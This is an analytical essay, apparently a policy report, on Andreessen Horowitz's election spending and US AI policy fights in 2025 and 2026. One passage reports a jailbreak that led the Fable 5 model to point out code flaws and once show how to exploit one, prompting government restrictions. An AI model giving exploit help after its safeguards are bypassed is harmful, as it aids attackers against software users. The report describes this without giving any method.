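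Estimates of a16z's total giving differ for similar reasons. Engadget's *Andreessen Horowitz is the midterm elections' biggest donor* cites a New York Times count of $115.5 million for the 2026 election cycle, including $47.5 million for Fairshake. Americans for Financial Reform, a group that campaigns for stricter financial rules, counted $74 million. Its total covers only gifts to the big crypto and AI committees since January 2025, so it probably leaves out a large gift to Fairshake in late 2024.

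Leading the Future spent $37.6 million across 50 races, in Citation Needed's count:

| | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting | $18.8 million | $10.6 million |
| Opposing | $0 | $8.2 million |

Republicans got 64% of the supporting money, or 56% without the $5.2 million spent on one candidate, Darline Graham, who was running for the Senate in South Carolina. The spending leans Republican, but an ordinary party group would give nothing to the other side. The bottom row looks more lopsided. The network attacked only one Democrat and none of the Republicans who also oppose overriding state AI laws, but one target is too few to prove a double standard.

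### The campaign against Alex Bores

That Democrat was Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly. He co-wrote the RAISE Act, a state law that requires large developers of frontier models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. He ran for Congress in New York's 12th district, in Manhattan, where the Democratic primary effectively decides who wins the seat.

Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026) reports that Leading the Future had spent $1.1 million against a New York congressional candidate by mid-February 2026, when Public First, a rival network that wants stronger AI safeguards, spent its first $450,000 supporting him. Anthropic has given millions to a nonprofit linked to Public First, though *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) notes that the company bars the use of that money on elections. Anthropic's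 chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave Public First $1 million.

By the vote on June 23, Leading the Future had spent $8.2 million against Bores. Public First had spent about $15 million for him, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Sledge puts the two networks' combined spending at $21.3 million, which would make Public First's share closer to $13 million. On either figure, Bores had more AI money behind him than against him, but he finished second to Micah Lasher.

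Lasher had been the favourite, and former mayor Michael Bloomberg had put $10 million behind him, as Fortune (2026) reported. Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so the seat did not go to an opponent of regulation. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) warned against reading the result as a simple victory for super PAC money. The spending may still have worked as a threat. State legislators considering an AI bill now know that it could bring millions of dollars in hostile ads, though they also know that safety donors might spend even more in reply.

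Bores is an odd target for a campaign on behalf of startups. His law is aimed at large developers, which include OpenAI but few companies that anyone would call Little Tech. Even if such rules also hurt startups indirectly, as a16z argues, the network's largest attack on any politician protected a large developer at least as directly as it protected a startup.

### The November 2026 results

Of the 28 candidates Leading the Future had backed by summer, 25 had won their primaries and one had lost, according to a news article that Rep. Lieu's office reposted. The group was much more cautious in the general election, spending about $10 million, mostly on safe seats. Five days before the vote, Sledge calculated that just 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Campaign finance observers told him that the groups had noticed how much voters disliked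 data centres and feared for their jobs.

The largest AI spending on a contested race backed Graham, who lost in South Carolina to the Democrat Annie Andrews. Andrews had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". In North Carolina's 1st district, Laurie Buckhout, a Republican whom Leading the Future had supported with $509,000 in her primary, also lost. Stan reports that the network finished with just over $20 million in the bank.

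Crypto lost far more money. Fairshake's side spent $64 million to keep Sherrod Brown from returning to the Senate, and he won. A Fairshake spokesman told a newsletter that the network had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, grouped the races by how close they were and found that Fairshake won all 74 where its candidate was a clear or likely favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. About half of its $154.5 million went to losers. (Her total is one race short of Fairshake's.) Her breakdown is the better guide to influence, since a donor can reach a 92% success rate by giving to people who were going to win anyway, though such gifts may still buy goodwill.

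White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, also found that crypto and AI groups had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the next morning. That figure can't be used to judge a16z's results because it combines groups that opposed one another. In Colorado's 8th district, for example, Public First had spent $600,000 to defeat the winning Democrat's opponent.

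Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry’s anti-regulatory efforts", but it has an interest in portraying the spending as ineffective. Republicans also lost Senate races in Texas, Iowa, Kansas and Maine, so a national swing against the party probably explains Graham's defeat better than her donors do. OpenAI's Sam Altman, who had no such interest, had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

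### Access or policy?

In *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* (2026), Mike Masnick, the editor of the technology blog Techdirt, argues that policy was never the real reason for the Trump endorsement, and that the founders wanted access and the power to write rules that would help them personally. He cites the July 2024 podcast, in which the founders complained that they had tried and failed to meet Biden, and that the SEC's chair, Gary Gensler, had ignored at least half a dozen requests. But Trump had hosted them for a three-hour dinner at his New Jersey golf club ten days earlier, around the time the manifesto came out, and they spoke warmly of knowing his family.

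The podcast shows that access mattered to the founders, but it doesn't rule out policy as a motive. They had met Biden's chief of staff, his national security adviser and his commerce secretary, which is more access than most industries get, and they still disliked the administration's policies. People who want to change a policy need to meet whoever makes it, so the two motives usually lead to the same behavior. The Harris letter is one of the few cases where they diverged, since Horowitz had access to Harris and the firm still held back.

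Later events fit Masnick's account better. By February 2026, a16z was regularly the first outside group that senior White House officials called when weighing moves that could affect AI companies, according to Bloomberg Law's *Andreessen Horowitz’s Rising Influence Over Trump-Era AI Policy* (2026). In March, Trump named Andreessen to his council of science advisers. The New York Times count includes $12 million from the firm and its founders to MAGA Inc., Trump's own super PAC. Trump was not on the ballot in that cycle and could not run for president again, so the money was most likely meant to win the goodwill of a sitting president.

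The firm does fund individual candidates in both parties. Follow the Crypto, another tracker of campaign filings, lists gifts that a16z partners made up to March 2026 to prominent House Democrats such as Katherine Clark, Pete Aguilar and Ro Khanna, and to Republicans such as Mike Johnson and Jim Jordan. These gifts and the $10.6 million that Leading the Future spent on Democrats match what the manifesto promised.

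The gifts to party groups, by contrast, went mostly to Republicans. The same list shows about $2.7 million for the Republican National Committee and four groups that elect Republicans to Congress, and $188,600 for the Democrats' Senate campaign committee. LittleSis, whose figures appear to be older, shows the founders giving slightly more to the Democrats' main Senate super PAC than to its Republican counterpart, so the imbalance may be recent. But a group that works to elect Senate Republicans has to help those who would regulate AI as well as those who wouldn't, so a donor who judged each politician on Little Tech alone would have little reason to fund it.

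## What became of the demands in law, 2025 to 2026

By December 2026, a16z had got much of what it wanted from the White House but very little from Congress, which had passed no law overriding state AI laws. In June 2026 Trump signed an order disclaiming any plan to license AI models, but within weeks his administration had made Anthropic withdraw two models and asked OpenAI to hold back another.

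McCune, Perault and Jai Ramaswamy, the firm's chief legal officer, published proposals and met lawmakers, and the firm sent the White House its recommendations in March 2025. Sriram Krishnan, a former a16z partner, became a White House adviser on AI. In the spring 2026 conversation that a16z published, McCune gave "our former colleague" part of the credit for the administration's AI policy. This is good evidence that the firm had access but weaker evidence that it had influence, because David Sacks, the venture capitalist who was then Trump's AI and crypto czar, already agreed with the firm on most of that policy.

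The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 gave a16z some of what it wanted on open source. The plan encouraged American developers to release open models, as the firm had asked in March, though thousands of others had also sent in suggestions. This encouragement did not give open models legal protection, and a later administration could withdraw it.

### The moratorium and the order against state laws

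The firm's most ambitious goal was preemption, in which federal law overrides state laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws as part of Trump's tax and spending bill. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on July 1 to remove the moratorium.

McCune said in the spring conversation that the moratorium "almost got done". That is a reasonable description despite the lopsided vote, because senators had been negotiating a five-year version until the day before. When the deal collapsed, even the moratorium's supporters voted to drop it.

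He also called the moratorium the right thing to do and said the public had misunderstood it. Perault pointed out that it exempted laws that apply to everyone, so a state could still have used its ordinary fraud law against someone who committed fraud with AI. But he admitted that the moratorium, which a16z backed, went further than the firm's own position of regulating use. For example, it would probably have blocked a state law giving victims of AI voice-cloning scams a right to extra damages, because that law would single out AI. The firm says states should be free to pass such laws. Perault said of the public argument about preemption, "I feel like we have lost it."

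In December 2025, Trump tried to do by executive order what Congress had refused to do by law. According to *The Evidence Gap* (Ramaswamy and Perault, 2026), the order told the Commerce Department to identify burdensome state laws and created a Justice Department task force to challenge them in court. A president can't repeal a state law, so the order could work only through lawsuits and pressure.

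Johnston (2026) makes the most direct claim that a16z was behind the order, writing in *Andreessen Horowitz is shaping AI policy* that the firm "successfully pushed for" it. His organisation, the Midas Project, campaigns against a16z's influence. The claim is plausible, given how often White House officials consulted the firm, but Johnston's summary does not show who asked for what.

States continued to introduce and pass AI bills after the order. Ramaswamy and Perault count more than 1,500 AI bills in 45 states by March 2026, more than in the whole of 2025. Illinois passed a safety law for frontier developers that year, joining California and New York. The threat of a lawsuit may have softened some bills, which a count would not show.

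### The constitutional argument

The task force can sue under the dormant Commerce Clause, among other grounds. The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate trade between the states. Courts infer from this that a state may not interfere too much with that trade, even where Congress has passed no law.

Ramaswamy and Perault divide the doctrine into three limits. A state may not favour its own businesses over those of other states, which AI laws rarely do. It may not regulate conduct wholly outside its borders, though how far this limit reaches is unsettled. And it may not burden interstate trade in a way that is "clearly excessive" compared with the local benefits. This last test is called Pike balancing, after the 1970 Supreme Court case *Pike v. Bruce Church*.

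Suppose a state requires model developers to publish summaries of their training data. Developers in other states spend $30 million a year on compliance, and the state's residents gain $20 million in benefits. A court might still uphold the law because the costs have to be clearly excessive relative to the benefits. Ramaswamy and Perault note that the Supreme Court has never explained what ratio would be too high. Judges also rarely have reliable figures for the costs or the benefits.

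Ramaswamy and Perault propose producing more evidence about the effects of state AI laws. States would attach an estimate of costs, benefits and alternatives to every AI bill, and review the results every six to twelve months. The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, which reviews federal regulations for the president, would analyse state laws that the attorney general or commerce secretary suspected of being too burdensome. Ramaswamy and Perault accept that better evidence would save some laws as well as defeat others, and they want the state that passed a law to document its benefits in court.

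The federal office answers to the same president whose Justice Department would be suing the states, so its estimates would not look neutral. The reviews would also undervalue laws against rare disasters. A safety law that cuts the yearly chance of a $10 billion disaster by 0.1 percentage points is worth $10 million a year on average, but in almost every year a review would record costs and no visible benefit. It is also a little strange that Perault objects to impact assessments for startups because of the paperwork, yet wants states to write something very similar about their own laws.

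The Supreme Court's 2023 decision in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* strongly supports the states. California had banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in tight confinement, though nearly all of its pork came from farms in other states. The justices left California's law in place and rejected the argument that large effects outside a state automatically make its law invalid. Six of the nine justices kept Pike balancing, so a challenge to a state AI law is still possible but would be hard to win.

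California can also point out that SB 53 exempts nearly all startups from its heavier duties, so few could claim that the burden is excessive. Colorado's AI law covers smaller companies, which makes it a better target for a legal challenge. But the company that sued over it in April 2026 was Elon Musk's xAI, which a16z has invested in but which is too large to count as Little Tech.

### A framework for Congress, then a bipartisan draft

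A statute would settle the matter more reliably than a lawsuit, because Congress can override state laws directly. In early 2026 the White House published a framework for such a statute, focused on children, communities, copyright and censorship. The White House asked Congress to override state AI laws that impose "undue burdens", but to let states keep their traditional police powers and their zoning rules.

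Perault welcomed the framework in the spring conversation because it dealt with harms such as fraud and contained few rules on development. The framework also divides powers between Congress and the states much as a16z's roadmap does. The resemblance is close enough to suggest influence but doesn't prove it, since a16z presents this division as ordinary constitutional law, and others might have reached the same division independently.

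McCune said that Democrats had three objections: they wanted more detail, they wanted safety rules like California's, and they would dislike anything that came from Trump. The second is more serious than he allowed, because preemption without federal safety rules would remove the state rules for frontier developers and put little in their place.

A bipartisan group in the House tried to meet that objection. On June 4, 2026, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 269-page discussion draft. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that it would override state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, but not laws about their use. In return, developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have to publish safety frameworks covering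 risks of more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in property damage, including risks from developers' internal use of their own models. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day. The largest labs would also face audits twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

The draft divided the regulation of AI use from the regulation of AI development as a16z wanted, but only for three years, and it adopted the kind of safety framework that McCune had just criticised. Trahan's office said the state safety laws would be "federalized", with state attorneys general helping to enforce the new federal version. It is unclear whether a16z supported the draft on these terms.

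AI safety groups attacked the draft from the other side. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that it would turn the current floor for state laws into a federal ceiling. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times, although Trahan and two other Democrats had helped release it.

### Thirty days of voluntary testing

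The demand for no licensing came under pressure in April 2026, when Anthropic announced its Mythos model. The company said Mythos could find and exploit unknown security flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, suggested that the government might approve AI models the way the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines.

Trump chose something much weaker. He planned to sign an executive order on May 21 but withdrew it at the last minute. *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, attributes the delay to doubts among Trump and his advisers and to opposition from technology executives. The revised order he signed on June 2 cut the period for government testing from 90 days to 30. It also added a clause about licensing, according to Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for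 AI Oversight* (2026). Both changes suited a16z, but neither account attributes them to the firm.

The White House's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, directs federal agencies to develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, which the government helps to choose.

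Taking part is voluntary, but Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) warn in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* that developers who refuse could find it harder to win government contracts or to become trusted partners themselves. Perault's broad definition of licensing can include voluntary schemes, and by that definition the order was already a step in the wrong direction.

Section 3(c) is a narrower victory for the firm than it first appears. It states that nothing "in this section" authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models. Officials therefore can't use the testing programme as the legal basis for a licence, but they can still use their existing powers under other laws, which section 5 expressly preserves. An executive order also can't prevent Congress from creating a licence.

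### Was it licensing after all?

The difference mattered ten days later, on June 12, when the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from Mythos 5 and the newly released Fable 5. Anthropic took both models off the market. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, explains that the department relied on export control law, and considers the department's authority plausible but the facts unclear.

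The stated worry was a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. It had led Fable to point out security flaws in code and, in one case, to show how to exploit one. The department lifted the order on June 30, and Fable returned the next day with conditions. According to Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference Fable 5 Returns Government Terms*, Anthropic agreed to search for its own security flaws, report malicious use and coordinate future launches with the government.

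Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reported that the White House had asked OpenAI to delay the broad release of GPT-5.6, and that OpenAI agreed to release it in stages.

Several observers concluded that the United States now had licensing in all but name. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, thought the OpenAI case had settled whether the government was singling out Anthropic. Fortune's *Anthropic Fable and Mythos are restored* (2026) called the arrangement "essentially a licensing regime". Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in Trump's White House and was about to join OpenAI, went further, arguing in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* that nobody, including the administration, knew what a developer had to do to get approval.

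For OpenAI and Anthropic in June 2026, the arrangement worked much like a licence. Some of the objections to that term are formal, since no law required a permit, the OpenAI measure was a request, and the order against Anthropic concerned models already on sale. But a company that has just seen its rival lose two products can't easily refuse a request, and a promise to coordinate future launches comes close to asking permission. The arrangement was arguably worse than an ordinary licence, because the companies had no published standard to meet.

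The companies waiting for approval were among the largest in the industry. Startups were affected only indirectly, when those that had built products on Fable lost access to it for more than two weeks. a16z usually warns of almost the reverse, that incumbents can afford to wait for a licence and startups can't. But waiting is expensive even for incumbents because, as Ball pointed out, a developer recovers much of a model's training cost in the first few months after release, before competitors catch up.

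### How a16z responded

In 2024 Andreessen and Horowitz endorsed Trump partly because they feared that Biden's reporting rules would lead to government control of AI models. Masnick (2026) compared those fears with what Trump had since done and wrote that the two founders had stayed silent ("crickets"). He also noted reports that the administration was furious with Meta, where Andreessen is a director, for refusing to let officials vet its models in advance.

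Masnick overstated the silence. Hyperdimensional records that Andreessen blamed the people who had warned about AI risks for provoking the government's response. Ball rejected this, arguing that the models' real capabilities had driven the restrictions and that officials had overreacted partly because others had spent a year playing down the danger. Coinlive, a cryptocurrency news site, describes a post in which Andreessen joked that AI regulators would once have banned horse-drawn carriages. In July, Horowitz defended open models against a "growing push to restrict" them (Horowitz, Jaffee and Puccini, 2026, *Ben Horowitz*) and discussed what would happen if a few frontier labs came to dominate the industry.

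In these reports Andreessen complains about the people who warned of AI risks and about regulators in general, but he does not criticise Trump. Searches found no statement by the firm's policy staff on the June order or the restrictions, although Perault had explained at length in the spring why such measures amount to licensing. Sacks, who had by then left his post as czar, wrote more directly that the country would abandon Trump's original pro-innovation strategy "at our peril", Axios reported.

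The founders have a possible defence. In the 2024 podcast that Masnick quotes, Horowitz said, "When things start happening that do need regulation, then we should regulate them." A model that can break into widely used software may be such a case. But the restrictions still conflicted with the firm's central demand, because they applied to the models and not to anyone who had misused them.

### The Senate draft and the slowdown debate

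By September 2026, Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz were negotiating an AI bill with Democrat Amy Klobuchar, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), which relies on Reuters reporting. The bill would let the government block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the developer could challenge the decision in court. It would also require developers to design their most advanced models with the aim of preventing catastrophes. The senators had not agreed on how much power the government should have or who should test the models, and they had not published any text.

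The bill would also override state AI laws, which a16z had wanted since 2025. In exchange, the firm would have to accept a power to block releases. That is licensing by Perault's definition, and a16z had opposed licensing since 2023. A right to go to court would make that power fairer than the June restrictions, though a startup might run out of money before winning its case. The firm's view of the draft is not publicly clear.

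The same month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk responded favourably. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed a law that would require outside testing, put evaluators inside the labs and let the government block risky training. A developer would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

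Sacks had already accused Amodei in August of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that issue driving licences. Kahn (2026) replied in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). This applies the manifesto's argument to an incumbent that is asking for rules.

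The charge fits some parts of the plan better than others. The expense of mandatory tests and resident evaluators would burden a new company trying to reach the frontier more than it would burden Anthropic. The waiting period would mostly help competitors, because the company with the strongest model would have to pause before exploiting its lead, and those a few months behind could use the time to catch up. Much would depend on which companies the law covered.

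Karpf, who had dismissed the manifesto as self-serving in 2024, is also suspicious of Amodei. He points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow, and objects to letting the industry regulate itself. But he blames the present danger on a handful of "unencumbered tech companies", so his distrust of incumbents leads him towards more public regulation, while a16z's distrust of them leads it towards less. It is unclear whether Andreessen or Horowitz answered Amodei's proposals directly.

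The Congress elected in November 2026 is likely to be less friendly to the firm. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, expects this Congress to want heavy regulation. He notes that any bill must survive a veto by a president who prefers a light touch, and hopes this will produce a modest compromise. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, so a16z's allies in the White House can probably stop a licensing law the firm dislikes. But they can't pass a preemption law without Congress, and if Congress and the president fail to agree, the state laws that a16z has spent two years trying to preempt will stay in force.
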